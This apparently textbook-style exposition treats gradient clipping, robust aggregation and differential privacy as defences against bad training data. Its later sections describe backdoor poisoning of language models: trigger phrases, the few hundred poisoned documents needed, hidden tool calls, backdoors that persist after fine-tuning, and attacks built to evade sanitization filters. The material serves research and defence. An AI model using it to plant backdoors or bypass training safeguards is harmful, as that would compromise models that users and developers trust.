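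m·r·x, where m = min(1, c/(|r| ‖x‖)).

The Hampel–Krasker estimator uses the multiplier m = min(1, b/(|r| ‖Ax‖)). This is the same as the multiplier for gradient clipping with threshold c if b = c and the scaling matrix A is the identity. Training a linear model with clipped gradients therefore computes a bounded-influence regression.

In the six-point example from the regression section, where the point at (20, 0) is wrong, the clipped gradients with c = 1 sum to zero at a slope of 0.92. Least squares gives a slope of −0.13, and the true slope is 1.

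The optimal estimator computes A from the data, whereas clipping fixes it in advance. The identity matrix, or a multiple of it, is the right choice if the inputs are spread equally in all directions. Otherwise the result depends on the units. If we measure x in tens, so that the six inputs become 0.1 to 0.5 and 2, clipping at c = 1 gives a slope of −0.14 in the original units, and a smaller c does not help. The change of units makes the bad point's input vector, including the 1 for the intercept, about twice as long as the others instead of up to 14 times as long. Clipping therefore hardly reduces its weight relative to theirs.

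### How far one example can move the weights

To find the influence curve, we move a fraction t of the data to an example with gradient g₀ and differentiate the estimating equation at t = 0, as before. If M is the derivative of the average clipped gradient with respect to θ, then

IF = −M⁻¹ clip(g₀), so ‖IF‖ ≤ c ‖M⁻¹‖.

If M is symmetric with positive curvature, the norm of M⁻¹ is one over the smallest curvature. It is large when the data barely constrain some combination of weights. For example, if clipping is rare and two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the smallest curvature is 0.01 and the bound is 100c, compared with c for uncorrelated inputs.

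The factor also grows when c is too small. As with Huber's ψ, a clipped example in linear regression adds nothing to the curvature, so fewer examples contribute to it as c falls. For the centre of a normal distribution, the bound is c/(1 − 2Φ(−c)), which never falls below 1.253.

In a network with more weights than examples, M is usually singular or nearly singular, so the bound is infinite or too large to be useful. But in a single step, one example can directly move the weights by at most ηc/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Its final effect can be larger because the other examples' gradients in later steps depend on the new weights.

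### Clipping the batch average

Many training programs clip the average gradient of the batch instead, mainly to prevent a few very long steps from disrupting training. This limits the length of the step, but not any one example's share of it.

Suppose 63 of the 64 gradients in a batch are (1, 0) and the last is (0, 1000). Their average is (0.98, 15.6). Clipping this average to length 1 gives (0.06, 1.00), so the last example almost entirely determines its direction. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging gives (0.98, 0.02).

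If the batch is the whole data set, clipping the average gradient doesn't change where training stops, because the clipped average is zero only where the average is zero. In the six-point example, training would still end at the least-squares slope of −0.13.

### Clipping and wrong labels

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar identity for classification. If the model is linear and each step uses one example, clipping at τ is equivalent to replacing the loss with one whose slope never exceeds τ/‖x‖ for an input x. If all inputs have the same norm, the new loss is a "Huberised" loss, which matches the original up to some point and is linear beyond it.

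Because a Huberised loss is still convex, wrong labels can still make it fail. Menon and colleagues showed that for every τ there is a data set that a linear model can classify perfectly, but on which symmetric label noise makes the best fit no better than guessing. They used a 2010 construction by Long and Servedio. With γ = 1/24, it has one point at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), all in the positive class. Any model that uses only the first coordinate, with a positive weight, classifies all four correctly.

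With 20% of the labels flipped, the logistic loss for a single point is smallest at a score of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The point (1, 0) therefore keeps the first weight near 1.4. The other three points are so close to the origin that their scores stay well below 1.39. Raising the second weight increases the score of (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it reduces the score of each point at (γ, −γ), so it lowers the total loss. The fitted weights are about 1.6 and 3.2, which give both points at (γ, −γ) negative scores and so misclassify half of the data.

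Menon and colleagues' remedy is to clip a different quantity, the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted probability p of the recorded label. For cross-entropy, this gives the partially Huberised loss

−log p if p > 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τp otherwise.

The partially Huberised cross-entropy loss never exceeds 1 + log τ. In a two-class model that gives the labelled class probability p, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the score has size 1 − p, so it is already bounded, like Huber's ψ. When p is below 1/τ, the gradient of the partially Huberised loss has size τp(1 − p). This falls to zero as p does, so the ψ-function redescends. "Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?" proves that, under symmetric noise, the best model for clean labels has a limited excess loss on the noisy ones. The limit is not zero, so the noise can still change the fitted model.

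They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiments. Each cell in the table gives the original accuracy on correctly labelled test images, then the replicated accuracy.

| Data and loss | Clean labels | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.4%, 95.8% | 40.6%, 44.0% |
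| CIFAR-10, with clipping | 88.3%, 89.3% | 44.2%, 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 91.6%, 94.8% | 72.2%, 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 66.6%, 75.4% | 11.4%, 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100, with clipping | 28.8%, 23.5% | 9.0%, 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100, partially Huberised, τ = 10 | 66.2%, 60.6% | 18.5%, 24.3% |

The rows for clipping are weak evidence about per-example clipping, because both teams clipped the average gradient of each batch of 64 or 128 examples. The results also depend on the threshold, which was 0.1 throughout. On CIFAR-100, clipping at this threshold lowered accuracy by about 40 to 50 points even with clean labels, probably because it made the steps too short. In the replication, the partially Huberised loss with τ = 10 did worse than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, but the loss with τ = 50 did as well on clean labels and slightly better on noisy ones.

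Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, vary the clipping threshold during training. At each step, their method fits two normal distributions to the losses and treats the one with the higher mean as the wrongly labelled examples. It then chooses the threshold that keeps the ratio of the two groups' average gradients near a set value. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong at random, replacing a fixed threshold with this method raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.2%. When the chance of a wrong label depended on the image, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 78.3%.

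### The bias from skewed gradients

Clipping can also bias a fit when every example is correct, because the clipped gradients may not average to zero at the weights where the original gradients do. Suppose we estimate a mean θ by minimizing half the squared error, and 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 10. The mean is 1. If we clip gradients at c = 3, their average is zero when 0.9θ = 0.1 × 3, so the estimate is about 0.33. If the 10s are correct values, clipping gives them too little weight, and more data will not remove the bias.

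Hampel's optimal estimators subtract a constant to prevent this bias, but ordinary clipped training has no such correction. Clipping still causes no bias in linear regression if the errors are symmetric, but with skewed errors even the slopes can be biased, as with Schweppe's estimator.

Classification gradients are skewed whenever one label is more likely than the other. If ‖x‖ = 1 and the true probability of the positive class is 90%, then at the correct prediction nine out of ten gradients have length 0.1 and the tenth has length 0.9 in the opposite direction. Clipping at 0.5 shortens only the tenth, and the prediction settles at 94%. Menon and colleagues showed that, for a Huberised logistic loss, the true probability can still be recovered from the score if the clipping threshold τ is at least 0.5, but with a different function from the usual sigmoid.

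### Limiting one record's effect for privacy

Differential privacy also limits how much one record can affect the output. A randomised procedure is differentially private at level α if changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^α. Someone who sees the output can then learn little about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

Private training, in the form Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds noise to per-example clipping:

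1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient to length c.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise to every coordinate with a standard deviation proportional to c.
4. Divide by the batch size and take a step.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most c, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy, because the output would still depend predictably on each record.

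According to *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026), Dwork and Lei recognised in 2009 that privacy and robust statistics both aim for insensitivity to small changes in the data, and proposed robust estimators as a starting point for private ones. Chaudhuri and Hsu connected privacy with the gross-error sensitivity in 2012.

The median shows both the appeal and the difficulty of the idea. In a normal sample of 1,000, replacing one observation typically moves the median by about 0.0025 standard deviations, while its standard error is 0.04. Noise large enough to hide the change would hardly affect accuracy. But privacy must hold for every data set, including unusual ones in which a single replacement moves the median a long way. The amount of noise can't simply be matched to each data set either, because it would then reveal something about the data.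 In Dwork and Lei's method, the analyst proposes a limit on the sensitivity, tests privately whether the data are far from any data set that violates it, and releases a noisy estimate only if they pass.

Later work showed that the connection holds generally in both directions. Georgiev and Hopkins showed in 2022 that a private estimator is automatically robust if it fails rarely enough. If an adversary changes m records, the probability of a bad answer grows by a factor of at most e^(αm). With α = 0.1 and 50 changed records, the factor is 148, so an estimator that fails on one in 10,000 clean samples would fail at most 1.5% of the time after the changes.

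Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, and separately Hopkins and colleagues, showed in 2023 how to convert robust estimators into private ones. For each possible output, we count how many records would have to change for the robust estimator to return it. We then draw an output at random, with probability proportional to e^(−α·count/2). Changing one record changes every count by at most 1, so the exponential and the normalising constant each change by a factor of at most e^(α/2), and each probability changes by a factor of at most e^α.

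The median of the nine sleep values without 4.6 is 1.3 hours. Moving the median to an output between 1.2 and 1.3 requires changing one value. Outputs down to 1.0 or up to 1.4 require two changes, those down to 0.8 or up to 1.8 require three, those down to 0 or up to 2.4 require four, and all others require five. If we set α = 1 and limit the output in advance to between −5 and 5 hours, it falls between 0.8 and 1.8 only 27% of the time. Nine patients are too few for this much privacy. With a thousand, the probabilities would fall off much faster away from the median. In many dimensions, computing the counts is the harder problem.

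Ng and colleagues studied privacy and robustness to contamination together, for data held on several servers, a fraction of which may be entirely corrupted. If the servers have equal sample sizes and privacy levels, the total added error is the sum of the error due to privacy and the error due to contamination, apart from logarithmic factors. If the servers differ, the total can exceed the larger of the two separate errors.

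### Replacing the average

Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but many bad gradients can still pull the average in the same direction. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a robust estimate of the mean. Researchers mostly study it for federated learning, in which n workers compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. Up to f of the workers are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything.

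The main rules work as follows:

- The coordinatewise median takes the median of each coordinate separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.
- Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the vector with the smallest total.
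- Centred clipping starts from a guess v, clips every difference xᵢ − v to length τ, and moves v by the average of the clipped differences.

If we repeat the centred clipping step with a fixed τ, it stops at the v where Σ clip(xᵢ − v) = 0. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that this v is a Huber estimate for vectors. As τ shrinks, the estimate approaches the geometric median.

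All five rules can tolerate just under half of the workers being bad. To compare their errors, Wang and colleagues list a coefficient κ for each rule such that

‖estimate − mean of good vectors‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of good vectors from their mean).

Their formulas give these values.

| Rule | κ, 10% bad | κ, 20% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Centred clipping | 1.0 | 4.0 |
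| Coordinatewise median | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 6.8 | 8.0 |

These are guarantees, so the actual errors may be smaller. The value for centred clipping also assumes that τ is computed from the spread of the good vectors and the distance from v to their mean, neither of which is available to the server.

### The cost of many dimensions

The bound in the previous table is weak in high dimensions because it depends on how far a typical good vector is from the mean. If each of d coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about √d, and an error of that order is very large when d is in the millions.

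With 10% contamination, the worst-case error of the median is 0.14 standard deviations in one coordinate. An attacker can cause this error in all d coordinates at once, for a total error of 0.14√d. The geometric median's worst-case error also grows with √d. If all the bad vectors lie far out in one direction, each adds a unit vector to the equation that defines the geometric median, while each good vector offsets a shift of size v by only about v/√d. The two sides balance when v is roughly 0.11√d.

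The best estimators avoid this growth. For Tukey's median, we take a candidate point, look at every plane through it, and find the smallest share of the data on one side. The estimate is the point for which this smallest share is largest. With a fraction ε of bad data, the true centre of a normal distribution has at least (1−ε)/2 of the data on each side of any plane. A point at distance t has at most (1−ε)Φ(−t) + ε on one side of some plane. It can therefore be the estimate only if

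Φ(−t) ≥ 1/2 − ε/(1−ε),

which limits t to 0.28 for ε = 0.1, whatever the dimension. The table gives the largest errors in standard deviations for large normal samples.

| Dimensions | Coordinatewise median | Geometric median | Tukey's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.1 | at most 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 11 | at most 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 112 | at most 0.28 |

The coordinatewise median has an error of order ε√d, and Tukey's median has an error of order ε. But no known algorithm computes Tukey's median efficiently in many dimensions.

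Spectral filtering offers a practical alternative. Suppose d = 10,000 and the bad vectors resemble good ones except that each coordinate is 0.5 higher. No single coordinate looks suspicious, but 10% of such vectors shift the mean by 5 in total. Along the direction in which all coordinates rise together, however, the bad vectors lie around 50 and the good ones around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance there is about 226 instead of 1. In general, if a small fraction ε of the data shifts the mean by s, it adds about s²/ε to the variance in that direction. The basic algorithm exploits this:

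1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance there is close to what good vectors would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove vectors at random, with probabilities proportional to their distance from the mean along that direction, and return to step 1.

If the good vectors have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, a filter with a suitable stopping threshold has an error of order σ√ε, where ε is the share of bad vectors. For normal data, more refined filters achieve an error of order ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantees hold for ε up to a small constant, such as 1/12 in some recent proofs.

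SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, applies the same idea to training on a single computer. It trains the model, computes each example's gradient at the fitted weights, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes examples with unusually large components along it. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to remove. A bad example can be hard to recognise from its inputs and label, but if it moves the fit, its gradient has to oppose those of the good examples. If the good gradients have bounded variance in every direction, SEVER ends near a point where their average is of order √ε or less. Such a point has a nearly optimal loss when the loss is convex, but it may be a poor local solution for a neural network.

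### A filter fast enough for networks

The slow part of filtering is finding the direction of largest variance. For a language model with 2²⁷ weights, the covariance matrix would have about 18 quadrillion entries. Earlier programs therefore split the vectors into chunks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtered each chunk separately, but small errors in hundreds of chunks could then add up again.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* with RandEigen, an algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data. It multiplies all the vectors by a random matrix that shortens them to roughly 100 × log d coordinates (about 1,900 for d = 2²⁷ weights) while nearly preserving the distances between them. It then filters the short vectors and averages the full-length versions of those that remain. RandEigen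 needs no estimate of the good vectors' variance, because it stops when the largest variance no longer changes between rounds.

Lee and colleagues tested it with 100 workers for the image tasks and 20 for the language model. In each case, 20% of the workers were malicious. The table gives accuracy under HiDRA, an attack designed to defeat filters that work in chunks and use a fixed threshold.

| Task | No defence | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
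|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Clothing images | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per step, compared with 37 to 40 for chunked filtering. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2 points. Against attacks that did not target filtering, the two methods were about equally effective in most cases. HiDRA exploits two features that RandEigen lacks, so these results don't show how RandEigen would perform against an attack designed for it.

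The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the term "near-optimal" suggests. Lee and colleagues prove that if fewer than 1/12 of the vectors are bad, the expected error is at most √20 (2/ε + 2) times the good vectors' largest standard deviation in any direction. This factor is 188 for ε = 5% and grows as ε falls. With 100 workers, the geometric median has a better guarantee. The 95 good vectors can vary in at most 94 directions, so their total variance is at most 94 times the largest variance in any direction, and the formula for κ limits the error to about 21 times the largest standard deviation. A bound that doesn't depend on d is an advantage only when the number of vectors is also large, so the case for RandEigen with few workers depends on the experiments.

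A small error in each step can also be harmful. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that a robust rule on its own does not make training provably robust, since tailored attacks have bypassed standard rules. Such an attack can hide in the ordinary noise of the gradients. If it shifts every step by 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction, the shifts add up to 500 over 10,000 steps, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds up to only about 100. Methods that reduce the noise in each worker's gradient make such shifts harder to hide. In 2020, Wu and colleagues were the first to combine such a method with the geometric median.

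### When honest workers hold different data

Every rule in this section treats an unusual vector as suspicious. That is reasonable if all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, but a hospital or a phone user may have unusual data for good reasons.

Suppose that, in one coordinate, six honest workers send 0 and five send 10. Their mean is 4.5, but their median is 0 even without an attack. Two attackers can change the median to 10 without sending an unusual value, because if they also send 10, most of the values are 10.

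Wang and colleagues derived a formula for this bias in centred clipping. When all the bad vectors pull in the same direction, the error is √(δ/(1−2δ)) times the honest workers' typical distance from their mean, where δ is the share of bad workers. The error is 0.35 times that distance with 10% bad workers and 0.58 times with 20%. The typical distance reflects real differences between workers, so it does not shrink when each worker collects more data.

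They proposed ignoring any vector farther than τ from the current estimate, which is hard rejection for vectors. In their example with 9 bad workers out of 19, the bad vectors were far away, and the estimate converged to the mean of the good ones while the Huber estimate did not. But the corresponding loss, like other redescending losses, can have several minima, and the rule may discard the vector of an honest worker with rare data. The threshold in their proof again depends on quantities the server would have to estimate.

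Another approach makes the workers' vectors more alike before applying a rule. Bucketing averages the vectors within random groups of s workers, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so groups of two lower the tolerated share of bad workers from 50% to 25%. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each vector with an average of those closest to it. According to the condition Wang and colleagues cite, this mixing improves the guarantee only if the share of bad workers is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than 1/9.

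In recent tests, how well robust rules worked depended on how much honest workers varied. *Giskard* (2026) tested a median with 25 malicious parties out of 100, who used full knowledge of the honest updates in their attacks. The median remained competitive with other robust rules when the parties' data differed moderately. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined auditors' estimates of how often a model gives positive decisions to different groups, with three adversaries for every ten honest auditors. The two standard robust rules it tested broke down as the auditors' data became more different. The paper's own method compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones instead of with other auditors' reports, and its error stayed between 0.019 and 0.045. The method needs a history for each source, which a server doesn't have for a worker that has just joined.

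## Judging whether robust training withstands deliberate poisoning

An attacker who poisons a model inserts or alters training data in order to change how the model behaves. Clipping, robust losses and robust aggregation limit what bad data can do, but the limit may not cover what a particular attacker wants. Four questions, asked in order, show which guarantee matters:

1. What can the attacker change? Some attackers control only labels or responses, others also control inputs, and a bad worker in federated learning controls whole gradients.
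2. How much can the attacker change? The budget may be a share of the data or a fixed number of examples.
3. Does the attacker know the defence? If so, tests against attacks designed without it show little.
4. What does the attacker want? The aim may be general failure on ordinary inputs, one wrong prediction, or a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger.

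*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model answers factual questions and ignores any wrong answer the user suggests. After poisoning, it agrees with the wrong answer when the prompt begins with a certain phrase. When the backdoor works, the model does this on nearly all triggered prompts, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%.

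| Aim | Guarantee that addresses it | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General failure | a limit on the error of the whole fit | behaviour on rare inputs |
| One wrong prediction | a certificate for that prediction, or a limit on the error under targeted attack | budgets above the certified number |
| Backdoor | a certificate for changes to the training data and the input together | triggers larger than the certified change |

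*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines the last guarantee precisely. Training and prediction together are robust at an input if the prediction stays the same whenever the training data change by at most R and the input by at most ρ. To cover a backdoor attack, ρ must be large enough to include the trigger.

### When the attacker sees the data

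Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* states that theory based on influence curves no longer applies when an adversary sees the clean sample before corrupting it. The influence curve describes independent draws from (1−t)F + tΔx, where x is fixed before sampling and t shrinks to zero. The adversary chooses each replacement after seeing all the observations, so the corrupted observations are no longer independent and the usual variance formula is not justified. The corrupted fraction also stays fixed, and a derivative at zero does not bound the effect of corrupting a fixed fraction.

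A limit on the error that holds with high probability for every possible replacement takes the place of the curve. For normal data in many dimensions, the *Short course* proves such a limit for Tukey's median when the adversary corrupts a fraction ε below 1/8. In large samples it is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε), or 0.52 standard deviations at ε = 10%. The corresponding limit under Huber's contamination model was 0.28.

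A limit of this kind applies to general failure. It requires the clean data to contain information about every direction in which the estimate can move, and a backdoor trigger can violate that condition.

### A trigger that no clean row contains

In a hypothetical example, a linear model predicts xᵀθ + βz, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. All the clean rows have z = 0. The attacker adds m rows with z = 1, whose responses all exceed the clean model's predictions by the same amount B.

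The coefficient β does not affect predictions for clean rows, so those rows provide no evidence about it. If θ stays at its clean fit, the clean rows' loss is at its minimum and the poisoned rows add m ρ(B − β), which is zero at β = B. Every Huber loss therefore fits the trigger coefficient at B, even with a single poisoned row and any number of clean rows. The cap k makes no difference because the poisoned rows' residuals are zero at this fit.

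A redescending loss has the same global minimum. A search that starts at β = 0 stays there if B is beyond the rejection point, but this protects only against large shifts.

Now add a penalty λβ²/2 to the sum of the losses. The condition for the minimum becomes

m ψ(B − β) = λβ,

so β is the smaller of mB/(m + λ) and mk/λ. (This keeps θ at its clean fit, which is accurate when clean rows are far more numerous than poisoned ones.) For B = 10, k = 1.345 and λ = 100, the values are as follows.

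| Poisoned rows | β, squared loss | β, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 250 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The Huber loss helps when there are few poisoned rows, regardless of the number of clean rows. The table is the same for a hundred thousand clean rows as for ten billion.

Dilution fails here because the influence of each row grows as fast as the poisoned fraction shrinks. When we average the loss over n rows, the curvature in the direction of β is only λ/n, so the influence curve gives a row whose score is capped at k an influence of kn/λ. Multiplying this by the poisoned fraction m/n gives mk/λ, which does not depend on n. Without a penalty, the curvature is zero and the gross-error sensitivity is infinite, even though ψ is bounded.

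The fraction m/n matters again if λ grows with the sample size n. Many programs minimise the average loss plus a fixed penalty λ₀β²/2, which is equivalent to setting λ = nλ₀. The upper limit on β is then (m/n)k/λ₀, so adding clean data weakens the trigger.

Per-example clipping has the same weakness if training makes a single pass over the data without a penalty. With learning rate η, batch size b and clipping norm c, each poisoned row can raise β by up to ηc/b. No clean row lowers it, so m poisoned rows can raise it by up to mηc/b, whatever the size of the data set.

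A small overall shift in the parameters therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose the model has a million other coefficients, each of size about 1. Raising β from 0 to 10 changes the parameter vector by about 1% of its length, but it adds 10 to every prediction where the trigger is present and leaves the rest unchanged.

### What clean test error can reveal

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study general failure by measuring how poison in pre-training affects a language model's performance on clean text. They prove that if the loss is smooth enough and a fraction ε of the data is bad, the parameters generally move by an amount of order ε and the clean loss rises by order ε². The proof requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction. The trigger direction in the illustration has no curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover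 it. Where the theorem does apply, a clean test can detect very little, because ε² is only one in a million when ε = 0.1%.

In their own training runs, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed a non-integer power of ε instead of the square law, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They suggest that heavy-tailed data combined with a form of clipping could explain this. If the share of clean values above u falls like u^(−q), clipping at τ removes clean signal of order τ^(−(q−1)), while the poison shifts the average by up to order ετ. The two effects balance at τ = ε^(−1/q), and the clean loss then rises like ε^(2−2/q).

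In the solvable regression model, this exponent applies when data are plentiful. When the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the sample, the exponent drops to q/(q+2). For q = 3 and 1% poison, the two laws give 0.002 and 0.06, ignoring constants, while the square law gives 0.0001. General damage can therefore be much larger than the smooth theory predicts. However, the experiments used random poison at higher rates than backdoor attacks do, and did not test for backdoors.

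### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter for every size, and also half and double that amount for the two smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

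The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

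Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

In the linear illustration, too, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, but β rises gradually, so the illustration does not explain why 100 documents failed and 250 worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success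 rate, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples.

More clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer in German. The prompts for these lists all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts contained other names or no name, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none of them were poisoned.

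Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. The poison consisted of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched non-7 test digits for 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%.

Their proposed explanation is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients. A version of the trigger illustration shows how it can work. Add a coefficient a for the training task itself, which every training row shares, and use squared loss with a penalty of 1 on a and 10 on β. The solution for n clean rows with response zero is

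β = B / (1 + 10/m + 10/(n + 1)).

With 100 poisoned rows and no clean ones, β is 9% of B, because the task coefficient can absorb most of the shift at a smaller penalty. Adding 1,000 clean rows raises β to 90% of B. The clean rows contain the task without the shift, so the trigger has to account for it. Anyone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore conclude that it is harmless.

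Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they left open whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed models through those stages. For one of the two kinds of poison it used, the backdoor's success rate in a 4-billion-parameter model was 1.1% after pre-training, 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. The final rate ranged from 1.9% to 22.4% over three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but later training did not remove this backdoor. Unpoisoned models never showed the behaviour.

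### Attacks designed around a defence

Many early defences removed outliers before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters, including distance from the class centre, training loss and distance from the nearest neighbours. The filters stopped the existing attacks. Koh and colleagues then designed new attacks to evade the filters, assuming the attacker knew the training method, the clean data and the test data. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's test error from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

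The filters failed because the poisoned points made one another look normal, much as leverage points can hide one another. Koh and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on the coefficients can make general failure worse, because it makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned points. A penalty that weakens a backdoor may therefore increase the damage from a different attack.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a weaker attacker, who knows the data and the model but not the defence. The attack balances damage against the risk of detection. It got past the leading defences for regression, and some defended models did worse than undefended ones. Most of these defences must also be given the fraction of poisoned data, which the defender rarely knows. The paper proposes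 another defence, BayesClean, which rejects points according to the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned points.

Tests of clipping with added noise have had mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that poisoned examples usually had larger gradients than clean ones and that their gradients pointed in different directions. Clipping with noise reduced the damage from attacks on the model's overall accuracy. It also blocked targeted attacks that used one poisoned example and made those that used several harder to carry out. It failed against one strong attack on overall accuracy, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

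*HaS-Nets* (2020) tested an adapted backdoor attack on a small network that classified clothing images, with a clipping norm of 4 and little noise. Conventional attacks succeeded 10–20% of the time and the adapted one 63%, possibly because its gradients were short enough to escape clipping. With a different network and more noise, the conventional attack did better, because the noise drowned out the shorter gradients. *HaS-Nets* calls the loss of clean accuracy from private training significant.

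In the linear illustration, clipping alone lets m poisoned rows raise β by up to mηc/b. If we also add noise with a standard deviation of σc to the sum of the gradients at each of T steps, β moves at random by about σηc√T/b. The ratio of the largest poisoning effect to this random movement is m/(σ√T), which is 2.5 for 250 poisoned rows, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps. The trigger is then only just distinguishable from the noise, but every other coefficient receives the same noise.

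Robust aggregation is not a complete defence either, as Lee and colleagues caution, because small shifts can add up over many steps.

### Certificates that count poisoned examples

A certificate proves that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction. In the simplest kind, a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, a separate model learns from each group, and the models vote. An added example can affect only one model, so it can change only one vote. If 35 of 50 models vote for one class and 15 for another, nine added examples leave the result at 26 to 24 in the worst case, while ten can produce a tie. The proof doesn't depend on what the added examples look like or whether the attacker knows the defence.

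Levine and Feizi introduced this method for deep networks as Deep Partition Aggregation. They certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each model trains on little data, which lowered accuracy to about 93% on the digits and 70% on the photographs, compared with roughly 99% and over 90% for ordinary training. Certifying an answer against the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues would require it to lead by more than 500 votes, and hence more than 500 separately trained language models.

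Private training gives a certificate without splitting the data, because changing m records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(αm). Suppose 99% of training runs produce a model that makes the same prediction on a given input. That prediction remains the most likely as long as 0.01 × e^(αm) is below one half, which holds for up to 39 changed records at α = 0.1 but only three at α = 1.

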